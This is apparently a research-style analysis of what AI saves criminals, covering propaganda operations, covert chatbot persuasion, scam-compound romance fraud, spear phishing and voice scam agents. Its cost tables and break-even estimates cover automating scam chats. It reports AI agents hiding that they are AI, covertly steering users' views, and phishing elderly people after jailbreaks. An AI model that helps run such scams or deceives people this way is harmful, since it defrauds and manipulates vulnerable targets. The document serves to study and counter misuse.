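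Propagandists also reuse text. If ten accounts post the same 40-cent text, the writing costs 4 cents per post, compared with 18 cents for a new machine draft. Musser replies that the quotas already account for this, because workers who copy and paste can meet a higher quota. That is reasonable for copying during the shift, but it doesn't cover a program that spreads a finished text over more accounts afterwards. In some of the large Twitter campaigns, software posted verses from the Quran, and a language model could hardly have lowered the cost of those posts.

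The better argument for using a model here is quality. Identical posts help investigators find a network, but a model can write a different version for each account. Musser's estimate of the savings doesn't include this benefit or that of more fluent writing in foreign languages.

The model also leaves out the cost of accounts and distribution. Musser assumes an established propaganda outlet that has already paid for its accounts, and notes that maintaining them can cost more than writing the posts. If writing is a fifth of an operation's budget, the 55% saving in the worked example cuts the total by only 11%. New accounts without followers cost little, as the previous section showed, and an operator can spread that cost over many posts, but accounts with a real audience are much harder to get.

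### The same calculation at newer prices

Model prices have changed since 2023, but the change has little effect on the result. In their CAPTCHA study, Wang and colleagues listed GPT-5 at one cent per 1,000 output tokens. At that price, a 40-token post costs 0.04 cents. If the model first reasons for 1,000 tokens, a draft costs about one cent, the same as Musser's average. The saving in the worked example would disappear only if a 2026 model cost 12 cents per draft, enough to buy 12,000 tokens at GPT-5's price.

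A free model gives the lower limit on cost, and a small open model run on the operator's own computer comes close to it. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that reviewing is five times as fast as writing and that half the drafts are usable. All costs are in cents per usable post.

| Wage and quota | Human writer | Model at 2.4 cents per draft | Model at 1 cent | Free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
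| $1.41 an hour, 25 posts | 5.6 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| $4 an hour, 10 posts | 40 | 21 | 18 | 16 |
| $9.53 an hour, 5 posts | 191 | 81 | 78 | 76 |

The model's price determines whether it saves money only when the alternative is the cheapest workers. At Musser's highest estimate for 2023, 2.4 cents, these workers cost less than using the model. Using a model priced at 1 cent costs about a quarter less than hiring them, and using a free one costs 60% less. For everyone else, nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage, so even a free model lowers the average threshold only from 25% to about 20%.

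So a fairly unreliable model can still save money. But the 70% limit on savings doesn't apply to operators who are willing to post without checking, as some now are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a man in rural Bangladesh who used a program that requested fake news from Claude in fixed batches, while another scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. With no reviewer to pay, the 40-cent post in the worked example costs about a cent.

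Musser's finding that monitoring has little effect has also held up fairly well. If the only alternative to a monitored model is human writing, the provider has to catch about 4% of outputs before a model with 75% usable drafts becomes the more expensive option. But if an open model works 90% as well, the operator will switch to it at a much lower detection rate, and monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

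OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help in late 2025 with planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other documents from this user describe teams trying out the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

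### What operations use models for

AI companies' threat reports show people using models for much more than writing posts. The Chinese user mostly had ChatGPT edit status reports. A campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina used it to write news articles, comments on those articles, and attacks on *Rolling Stone*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two probably Chinese groups that asked for political cartoons and comments in bulk. One also asked for code to automate social media logins.

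The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* listed research, writing and translation as the main uses of Gemini in influence operations, and reported no evidence of successful automation. The May edition added that operators were getting better at building tools for their own work. Google had not found the material operators made with Gemini in circulation, so it gave no audience figures.

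Many of these operations still employed people. One report by the Chinese user counted 300 operators in a single province. The Argentine campaign included a contractor in Pakistan, whose instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to write employment contracts for a radio station, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire.

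Anthropic often describes the benefit as work that would otherwise need a whole team, but does not estimate what the team would cost. The freelance rates in the previous section allow a rough estimate for one case. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. At $3 an article, the 2011 price on Freelancer.com, people could have written them for about $27,000. The real cost would be higher, because that price is old and many of the languages have fewer cheap writers. Still, a company with paying clients could probably have afforded it. The man in Bangladesh may well have been unable to hire anyone, in which case the model let him do something he otherwise couldn't.

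### How many people saw the posts

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to 6. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations in its September 2026 report. One was rated 1, three were rated 2 and three were rated 3. The Central African operation was rated 4 because its material aired daily on FM radio.

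| Operation | What the model produced | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | Articles for fake news sites | Little visible engagement |
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | No real people, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts | The outlets' existing audiences; about 2,000 views for one matched Telegram post |
| Chinese groups on US technology | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts |
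| Argentine campaign | Articles and comments | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets |

Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that state media reached the most people. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a group used Claude to automate operations that reached tens of thousands of real accounts. That sounds more successful, but reaching an account is a much weaker result than changing its owner's mind.

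The Chinese user's own figures also show little engagement. The unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments, even though it had an incentive to make its work look good.

The clearest evidence on what determines reach comes from a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. Its operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

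The example also shows that cheaper writing would help little compared with posting from a larger account. If each tweet cost 40 cents to write, the writing cost per 1,000 views was about $7 for the least popular tweet and a quarter of a cent for the most popular. Reducing the cost per tweet to 18 cents would cut both figures by 55%. Posting from the larger account would cut the writing cost per 1,000 views by a factor of more than 2,600, although getting such an account could be expensive.

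Some operators needed little new text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that promoted an index favorable to Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts advertising the site. These posts typically got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

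AI may help more by hiding where a campaign comes from. The Burke operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. They were less careful with their other material. One article called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word. A German speaker would also have caught this mistake, but the operators would have had to pay one.

These reports cover only operations that the companies caught, in some cases before they had built an audience. They also don't compare these operations with similar campaigns written by people, which may have been just as unpopular. The reports are good evidence that cheap text does not attract an audience by itself, but they can't show whether AI made a campaign more or less effective.

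### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Even a large audience is useful to a propagandist only if some people change their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, set out to compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with that of ordinary campaigning. They counted both steps that persuasion requires, receiving a message and then accepting it, whereas Musser's model ends before either one.

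Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps in ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

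Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so it includes zero.

The researchers struggled to get the message to people, even though they controlled the chatbot and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

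The people who did receive the message were not very persuaded either. Velez and colleagues estimate that opinions shifted by 0.068 standard deviations among those who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the experiment. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not move more. The covert passages were short. The median per conversation was 54 words of text naming basic income, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

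Timing may explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks before the final survey. Among participants whose chats had offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. These participants used the chatbot differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

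The experiment also did not test a network of fake accounts, which, unlike a chatbot, can raise a subject at any time and make it seem that many people agree. But the chatbot had a regular audience that had used it for a month, which most of the operations in the threat reports lacked. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if it were real and reached enough voters.

Participants who received the covert messages also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An open conversation is far more persuasive, but a propagandist can't easily get strangers to sit through one. Scammers and fundraisers deal with people who have already replied, and AI has outperformed professional fundraisers in that setting, as a later section describes.

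## Romance scams run from scam compounds

Most of the work in a romance scam is chatting with someone who has already replied. A lot of it happens in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are captives. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office, cites estimates of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries in the scam workforce. Hansen (2026), in *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia’s scam centers*, describes the system as "paid but forced labor". Human work hardly gets cheaper than this, so an AI agent should find it hard to beat on cost. (A later section discusses the ethics of using coerced labor as a baseline.)

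Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior or specialist jobs. To study AI as a possible replacement for the workers, the researchers then had an AI agent and human partners try to win the trust of the same volunteers.

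### Hook, line and sinker

The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the Hook, workers send large numbers of "wrong number" texts or approach people on dating sites. Within a few conversations they find out a target's job, family situation and investment experience, and the team decides whether to continue. In the Line, a worker chats with the target every day for weeks or months, playing a wealthy and attractive friend or partner who sometimes mentions investing. Once the target trusts this person, a senior specialist takes over for the Sinker. The specialist steers the target to a fake cryptocurrency platform, shows some early profits, and then presses for larger and larger sums.

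Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on the Hook and the Line. The abstract applies this figure to scam labor in general, although one division is weak evidence for that. Still, 127 of the 145 insiders described handing targets over to someone else, so the split between chatting and taking the money seems to be common. The chatting is heavily scripted. One survivor said workers could just copy and paste, although they also had training in how to give a target "emotional value".

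From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to give rough drafts a more upper-class tone, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and write replies based on the chat history. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A minority of operations were testing more automation, such as having one worker use a model to answer several targets at once.

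Nobody reported an AI agent that ran the whole Line stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for model access. If they are right, AI offers no saving on the largest part of the workforce. The claim can be checked, at least roughly, but the first question is whether an agent can do the job at all.

### A week of texting

For their experiment in early 2025, Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text with two partners on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI agent and the other a person. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The AI Security Institute's romance-scam scenario instead graded the advice a model gave to the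 scammer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarized each day's chat for the agent to refer back to. Other parts of the system made the agent seem human by breaking long replies into short messages, adding typos and delays, and restarting the conversation after a long silence unless the volunteer had signed off. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

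| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% (about 10 of 22) | 18% (4 of 22) |
| Average trust score, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 |

The gap in trust is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). It was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, while the AI's lead in perceived reliability was too small to be conclusive. Volunteers also sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was a chatbot. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which, but by then they were looking for signs of it.

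The app result is weaker than the percentages make it look. Everyone received both requests, so only people who agreed to one and refused the other count as evidence of a difference. If the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

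The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle game and the AI recommending a productivity app that it described as its own work. The researchers used different requests so that volunteers wouldn't get suspicious, but some people with no interest in a puzzle game might try a friend's project. Installing an app also costs nothing, and Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% does not predict how many people would hand over money.

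Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out for lack of time or interest. Scammers lose targets for the same reasons. If all ten count as refusals, the AI's success rate falls to 31% and the human's to about 13%. The volunteers who stayed had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment also can't show whether an agent would get strangers through the Hook.

The human partners weren't scammers, which is the biggest problem for a hired-labor baseline. According to the paper, they were university staff with six hours of training, although Greenberg calls the human an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better, since they have months of practice and may be beaten if they fail. That seems right about skill, but a real scammer manages dozens of chats at once during a 16-hour day and probably gives each target less attention than a university employee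 did.

The experiment compared an AI agent with trained staff, but the gang's actual alternative is a worker who pastes messages into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. That worker may already have some of the AI's advantage in tone and patience. The experiment is decent evidence that an agent could keep up a friendly relationship for a week, even with early-2025 models, but poor evidence that replacing a compound's workers with agents would more than double its success rate.

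### What a captive worker costs

*The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports base pay of $300–700 a month for workers who are paid at all. A worker who earns $500 a month for 16-hour days, with one day off a month, makes about $1.08 an hour. A coerced worker in Laos reported higher pay, $1,200 a month, in an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Yihao Lu, a captive bookkeeper who tells his story in Little Red Podcast's *The Pig Butcher’s Payroll*, received 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a month for 100-hour weeks in 2022.

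Gangs often pay less than the salary they promised. All the victims OHCHR interviewed faced deductions, and none received the full amount. Amerhauser and Thill describe someone who worked 70 hours a week and spent an entire $600 salary repaying debts to the employer.

But compounds in Cambodia have also reportedly bought workers from one another for $1,000 to $15,000 each, depending on the workers' skills and how scarce workers are. The compound then has to house, feed and guard them, and pay for protection. One trafficking victim alleged that a manager in Cambodia paid the local police $30,000 a month, which would come to $100 each for 300 workers.

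The table converts these figures into a monthly cost, assuming that workers stay for a year. The upkeep figures are guesses. Gressel and colleagues say only that workers handle "dozens" of conversations, so the table uses a range of 24 to 60.

| | Unpaid worker | Paid worker | Expensive worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $500 | $1,200 |
| Purchase price, spread over a year | $83 | $417 | $1,250 |
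| Upkeep, guards and bribes (assumed) | $100 | $250 | $500 |
| Cost per month | $183 | $1,167 | $2,950 |
| Chats at once | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Cost per chat per month | $3.05 | $32.42 | $122.92 |

The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, so "trafficked labor is cheap" could describe very different costs. Reselling a worker would lower the cost, because the compound would get back some of the purchase price.

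### What the same messages cost

The agent in the experiment wrote messages of 10 to 30 words, or about 50 tokens at most. Most of the cost of running such an agent comes from input, because for every reply the model has to reprocess its persona, the plan for the day, the summaries of earlier days and the recent messages. The paper doesn't give token counts, so the estimates below assume 3,000 to 10,000 input tokens per reply.

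For the middle case, suppose the agent sends 40 replies a day in each chat and reads 5,000 tokens for each reply. In a month, it sends 1,200 replies, reads 6 million tokens and writes 60,000. Wang and colleagues' CAPTCHA study lists GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, reading costs $7.50 and writing costs 60 cents, for a monthly total of $8.10 per chat.

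Model prices in 2026 vary widely, so the next table adds a cheaper model from the same 2025 list, Gemini 2.5 Flash (30 cents and $2.50), and an invented premium model ($5 and $25). Each column matches the worker in the same column of the last table. The totals are realistic for a person, since each worker would have to send 1,200 to 1,440 messages a day, or one every 40 to 48 seconds for 16 hours.

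| | Unpaid worker's chats | Paid worker's chats | Expensive worker's chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per chat per day | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Tokens read per reply | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Worker, per chat per month | $3.05 | $32.42 | $122.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.62 | $1.95 | $5.63 |
| GPT-5 | $2.55 | $8.10 | $23.40 |
| Premium model (invented price) | $9.75 | $31.50 | $92.25 |

On these estimates, a premium model costs about three times as much as an unpaid worker, so the insiders' claim holds for that comparison. It fails for paid workers, since GPT-5 costs a quarter as much as they do, and the cheapest model costs less than even an unpaid worker. The insiders may well have been right about the models and prices they knew in 2024 and early 2025, but their claim is probably now wrong for most compounds that pay workers anything like the reported wages.

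The comparison omits several of the model's costs. The agent in the experiment made extra calls to decide whether to send an emoji or restart a conversation, and a model that reasons before replying would write more tokens. However, many providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, which would lower the cost because most of each prompt repeats the previous one.

The savings also have to cover the cost of building the agent. Replacing paid workers with GPT-5 saves $24.32 per chat each month, which would cover a build cost of $50,000 (another invented figure) after about 2,050 chat-months. A division with 260 chat workers, each handling 36 targets, would reach that volume in a week. Replacing unpaid workers saves only 50 cents per chat each month, so the same division would need more than six months to break even, even if each worker handled 60 targets.

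Ransoms complicate the comparison because they can make a worker's net cost negative, which no model can undercut. Families have paid $3,000 to $100,000 to get someone out, according to Amerhauser and Thill. If the family of an unpaid worker pays $3,000 after a year, that is $250 a month, more than the $183 a month the worker costs. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind the experiment, told Greenberg that this income may be one reason the gangs don't yet feel forced to automate. But many families can't pay, and those who do may pay far more than $3,000, so ransom income per worker is hard to estimate.

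Providers could make automation more expensive by detecting scammers and closing their accounts, but they would currently struggle to detect them from the chats alone. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 invented week-long conversations covering the Hook and the Line. The tools flagged some of the conversations, but always for an innocent remark, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness that one tool classed as harassment.

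Anthropic told Greenberg that it had since added fraud detection, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers think this figure covers conversations in which the scammer asks for money, but in their design a human takes over before then, so the model handles only friendly chat. They also retested whether newer models would disclose that they were AIs. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, while Claude Opus 5 did under pressure but never in response to a simple question.

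### Labor costs compared with takings

Even a large saving on chat labor may add little to a gang's profits. Lu's records show that his syndicate took $4.4 million from 214 victims in five months, or about $20,600 each. He describes around 70 people crammed into one room. If they were the whole chat workforce and each earned $700 a month, their pay over those five months would have been $245,000, less than 6% of the takings. Money launderers, who usually kept 20%, would have received $880,000.

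An agent that brought in 10% more victims would therefore be worth more to a gang than free labor. It would add $440,000 in takings, or $352,000 after laundering, while paying workers nothing would save $245,000. This makes the trust result more important than the insiders' complaint about cost. A gang should be willing to pay for a premium model if it persuades even slightly more people, and to avoid a cheap one that puts targets off.

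Compounds use people for the Sinker, the final stage, for the same reason. Insiders said it was too important to risk on automation, since one mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialists who handle it are also a small share of the payroll, so automating their work would save little while putting all the income at risk.

### Which targets are worth pursuing

Cheaper labor can also change whom scammers pursue. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of targets as a problem of false positives, meaning people who reply and take up the scammer's time but never pay. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to carry on a conversation with each person who replies.

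Because of that cost, he argues, scammers make their emails implausible on purpose. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) explains that a more believable email would bring in more victims but lower profits, because the scammer would spend too long on people who never pay.

Pursuing a target pays when

chance of success × gain > cost of the pursuit

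Suppose a successful scam brings in $5,000, a little more than the average romance-scam transfer of $4,593 that Amerhauser and Thill report for 2023. If pursuing a target costs $50, the scammer breaks even when the target has a 1% chance of paying. If it costs $2, a 0.04% chance is enough. These costs are close to the estimates above, in which a month and a half of chat costs about $49 with a paid worker and $3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

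In an invented example, a believable opening message gets 10,000 replies, and 10 of those people would eventually pay $5,000. An implausible one gets only 200 replies, but 5 of those people would pay.

| | Profit at $50 per pursuit | Profit at $2 per pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible message (200 replies, 5 victims) | $15,000 | $24,600 |
| Believable message (10,000 replies, 10 victims) | −$450,000 | $30,000 |

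At $50 per conversation, the scammer has to use the implausible message and give up half of the possible victims, but at $2 the believable message is more profitable. Automation saves $9,600 on the original 200 conversations, but the scammer's profit rises by $15,000 and the number of victims doubles from five to ten. A study that counted only the labor savings would therefore understate the scammer's gain and leave out the additional victims.

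Compounds seem to choose targets as Herley's argument predicts. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Lu's syndicate targeted women aged 30 to 50, partly because older people needed so much help installing the fake investment app on phones that blocked it. Older targets may have had savings and trusted the scammer, but helping them took too long. An AI agent that could talk them through the installation would make them worth pursuing, and compounds might stop screening by age.

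Still, small costs can change the result of this example. If launderers take 20% of the money, the two messages earn almost the same at $2 per pursuit ($19,600 and $20,000). Automation also doesn't change the cost of reaching people. Lu said WeChat might ban an account that sent as few as five friend requests aday, and replacing accounts was expensive. Gressel and colleagues report that identities for setting up profiles often cost $70–100. If an $85 profile yields 50 conversations before the platform closes it, that adds $1.70 to the cost of each conversation, and pursuing all 10,000 people becomes much less attractive than pursuing the 200.

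The specialists could also become a bottleneck. A gang with ten times as many trusting targets would need more specialists to take their money, or would have to pass over the less promising targets. Herley's threshold would then apply at the Sinker stage, where human labor is still expensive, and the gang would keep filtering targets there.

### AI inside the compounds

So far, the gangs have mostly bought AI that helps them use their workers. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines told investigators they used. The report comes from C4ADS, a nonprofit that researches illicit networks, which worked with the Associated Press on the investigation.

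One program, KT Smart Translation, translates chats in over 100 languages and includes a GPT-4 chatbot that helps a worker play a role, such as a technical expert. Another, SCRM Champion, collects messages from 15 platforms on one screen, suggests or sends replies, and lets one scammer pass a target to the next. A third, CloudSeven, takes random screenshots of workers' desktops and writes reports on their behavior for managers.

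These tools make hired labor cheaper and more productive. Di Girolamo points out that translation lets scam operators recruit workers regardless of language, which gives compounds a much larger pool of people to exploit. Automated monitoring should let fewer managers control more captives. Both changes make it harder for a fully automated agent to compete, because the human baseline improves along with the AI. The evidence mainly covers what the software can do and doesn't show how many compounds use each feature or how much they save.

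OHCHR likewise describes wide and growing use of AI for scripts, translation, deepfakes and finding targets, but notes that scams often still need direct human contact. It adds that criminals use models to search social media for people in financial difficulty, whom they then trick into coming to work in the compounds. AI therefore helps to recruit human workers, even though it might have been expected to replace them.

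### Raids and the price of labor

Police pressure may encourage automation more than falling model prices do. A gang that loses workers in a raid also loses what it paid for them. If a gang buys the paid worker in the earlier table for $5,000 and a raid frees them after three months instead of a year, the worker's monthly cost rises from $1,167 to $2,417. The cost per chat rises from about $32 to $67, while GPT-5 still costs $8.10 per chat. Raids can also make workers scarcer, which raises the price of replacements.

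Authorities have carried out some large raids. About 7,000 people left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025. That October, Myanmar's military entered KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and announced that it had shut the site down, but civil society groups doubted this (Fortune, 2025). Cambodia declared in 2026 that it had closed all its large compounds. At one abandoned site, officials showed journalists more than 11,000 mobile phones, according to Marketplace's *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (2026).

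Scam operations have reportedly responded to raids mostly by moving. OHCHR says that they often resume or relocate soon after a raid and quickly replace the workers who were freed. Survivors described managers who knew of raids in advance and hid workers or took them to other sites. Marketplace reports that scammers in Cambodia can shift to smaller premises, and that others are setting up in Sri Lanka and Madagascar. A raid raises labor costs only temporarily as long as new recruits are easy to find.

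Gangs might still choose AI agents because they could then work from smaller sites. A compound with thousands of captives needs land, guards and the protection of officials, and investigators can see it from the air. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organization, told Greenberg that with AI the same business could fit into a two-bedroom apartment. The specialists who take the money could work there, and the gang would no longer need captives to do the chatting. None of the interviews or investigations has yet documented a gang that works this way. Automation would not necessarily free the people already inside the compounds, since a gang that no longer needs them to chat could still sell them or demand a ransom.

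## Phishing emails, scam calls and fundraising

Researchers can test phishing emails and scam calls on volunteers fairly easily because each takes only minutes, whereas a romance scam takes weeks of chat. Most experiments so far compare AI with skilled, well-paid people or have no human comparison. Experts are hard to match on quality, but their time is so expensive that almost any alternative costs less.

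### Spear phishing by experts and by AI

Spear phishing means sending phishing emails tailored to a particular person or group. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tried four kinds of email on 101 people from in and around universities. The volunteers thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The researchers assigned them to groups at random and counted how many clicked a link.

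The control group received a piece of ordinary spam, which the researchers had edited until email programs stopped blocking it. The second group received an expert-written invitation to join a research project. For the third, an AI agent searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email based on what the agent found. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

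The table also gives the profit per hour that Heiding and colleagues estimated for an attacker using each method.

| | Clicked | Human time per email | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, Russian wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 min | −$33.10 | −$4.00 |
| Expert | 54% | 30 min | −$31.10 | −$2.00 |
| AI | 54% | 1 min | $65.70 | $94.80 |
| AI with corrections | 56% | 4 min 24 s | $7.40 | $36.50 |

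With about 25 people per group, the AI's true click rate could be up to 28 percentage points above or below the expert's. Both had clearly higher click rates than ordinary spam. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the click rates are mainly of historical interest, but the profit model still shows how much the result depends on which human the AI is compared with.

profit per hour = (click rate × conversion rate × takings per victim − fees) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

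Heiding and colleagues assumed that each victim loses $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is the median conversion rate in lawful online marketing. They counted fees of 1 cent per email for internet domains, plus 4 cents for the AI. For wages, they used the US average of $34.55 an hour and the Russian average of $5.47. They left out the time it takes to get money from someone who has clicked, so all their profit estimates are probably too high.

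### The same emails with cheaper workers

Replacing the Russian wage with a lower one doesn't change the AI's lead in this model, because the formula subtracts one hour's wage from every method. The AI stays about $97 an hour ahead of the expert. Profit per hour is a sensible measure for a lone attacker with limited time, but a gang with plenty of low-paid workers and a limited list of targets would care more about profit per target.

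According to the abstract, AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This figure probably assumes the model's most favorable conversion rate, 7.9%. At that rate and the Russian wage, AI earns $338.60 an hour and the expert earns $6.10. Per email, however, AI earns $5.64, less than twice the expert's $3.07.

The model also includes expert work that nobody did. Its 30 minutes per email include research on each target, but the expert wrote one email for the whole group. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each.

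The next table shows the cost per click, counting each click as a usable result. The lowest wage is the previous section's estimate for a scam-compound worker on $500 a month. The table assumes all writers do as well as the expert.

| Hourly wage | Separate email for each target | One email for 25 targets | AI with a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34.55 | $31.91 | $1.29 | $1.16 |
| $5.47 | $5.07 | $0.22 | $0.26 |
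| $1.08 | $1.02 | $0.06 | $0.13 |

For separate emails, AI is 27 times cheaper than a person at the US wage and 8 times cheaper at the compound wage. But when one email can go to a group, AI saves almost nothing at the US wage and costs twice as much as the cheapest worker. Lower model fees would reduce AI's cost, since they make up 4 of the 7 cents it costs per email at the compound wage.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's email suited a group of students and researchers and would probably do worse with a more varied audience. Many copies of one text are also easier for a spam filter to recognize. AI therefore has its clearest cost advantage when targets have little in common and each needs a different email.

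The wage also affects how soon the system pays for itself. Heiding and colleagues put its development cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. The system becomes cheaper than paying people to write separate emails after about 3,400 clicks at the Russian wage and 18,000 at the compound wage. Coding agents have probably made such a system much cheaper to build since then.

This recalculation is weakest on email quality, because a worker paid $1.08 an hour may well write worse emails than a phishing expert. At a 2.35% conversion rate, each click is worth $3.20, so a click rate ten percentage points lower would cost the gang 32 cents per email, which is more than the entire cost of the AI. Switching to AI would lose the gang about 5 cents per target if the worker's shared email drew as many clicks as the expert's, but gain it about $1.30 if that email drew only as many as ordinary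 spam. The experiment can't narrow that range because it didn't test emails written by low-paid workers.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses a baseline closer to what criminals send. One group of participants read three AI-written emails, and another read three real spear-phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also read two harmless emails and rated how suspicious each email seemed. These ratings don't supply the missing click rate, and the researchers say testing the emails on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns.

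### Older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails, including one that offered free coffee at a charity event, to 108 older people in California who had agreed to join a study of email behavior. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. Emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91, while those from GPT and DeepSeek models got none out of 73.

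The click rate per email was about 4.5%, far below the 54% in the earlier study. The drop doesn't mean AI had become less persuasive, because these emails came from templates rather than research on each person, and the volunteers were different. The researchers also note that receiving several emails within a few days may have made people more cautious.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than the phishing they already receive. AI can't have saved much labor either. In the 2024 study, writing an email by hand took about ten minutes once the research was done. At the Russian wage, that costs 91 cents, or one cent per recipient if the template goes to 91 people.

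### Automated scam calls

The labor of a phone call is harder to spread across targets, because a caller can usually talk to only one person at a time. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each. The agent had to persuade its target to give up passwords or codes, then use them on real websites. In one run, it logged in to a Bank of America account and transferred money out.

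The researchers played the victim and believed whatever the agent told them, so the experiment tested whether the agent could carry out the steps of a scam but didn't test whether it could persuade anyone. The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts. Many failures came from mishearing a username or password.

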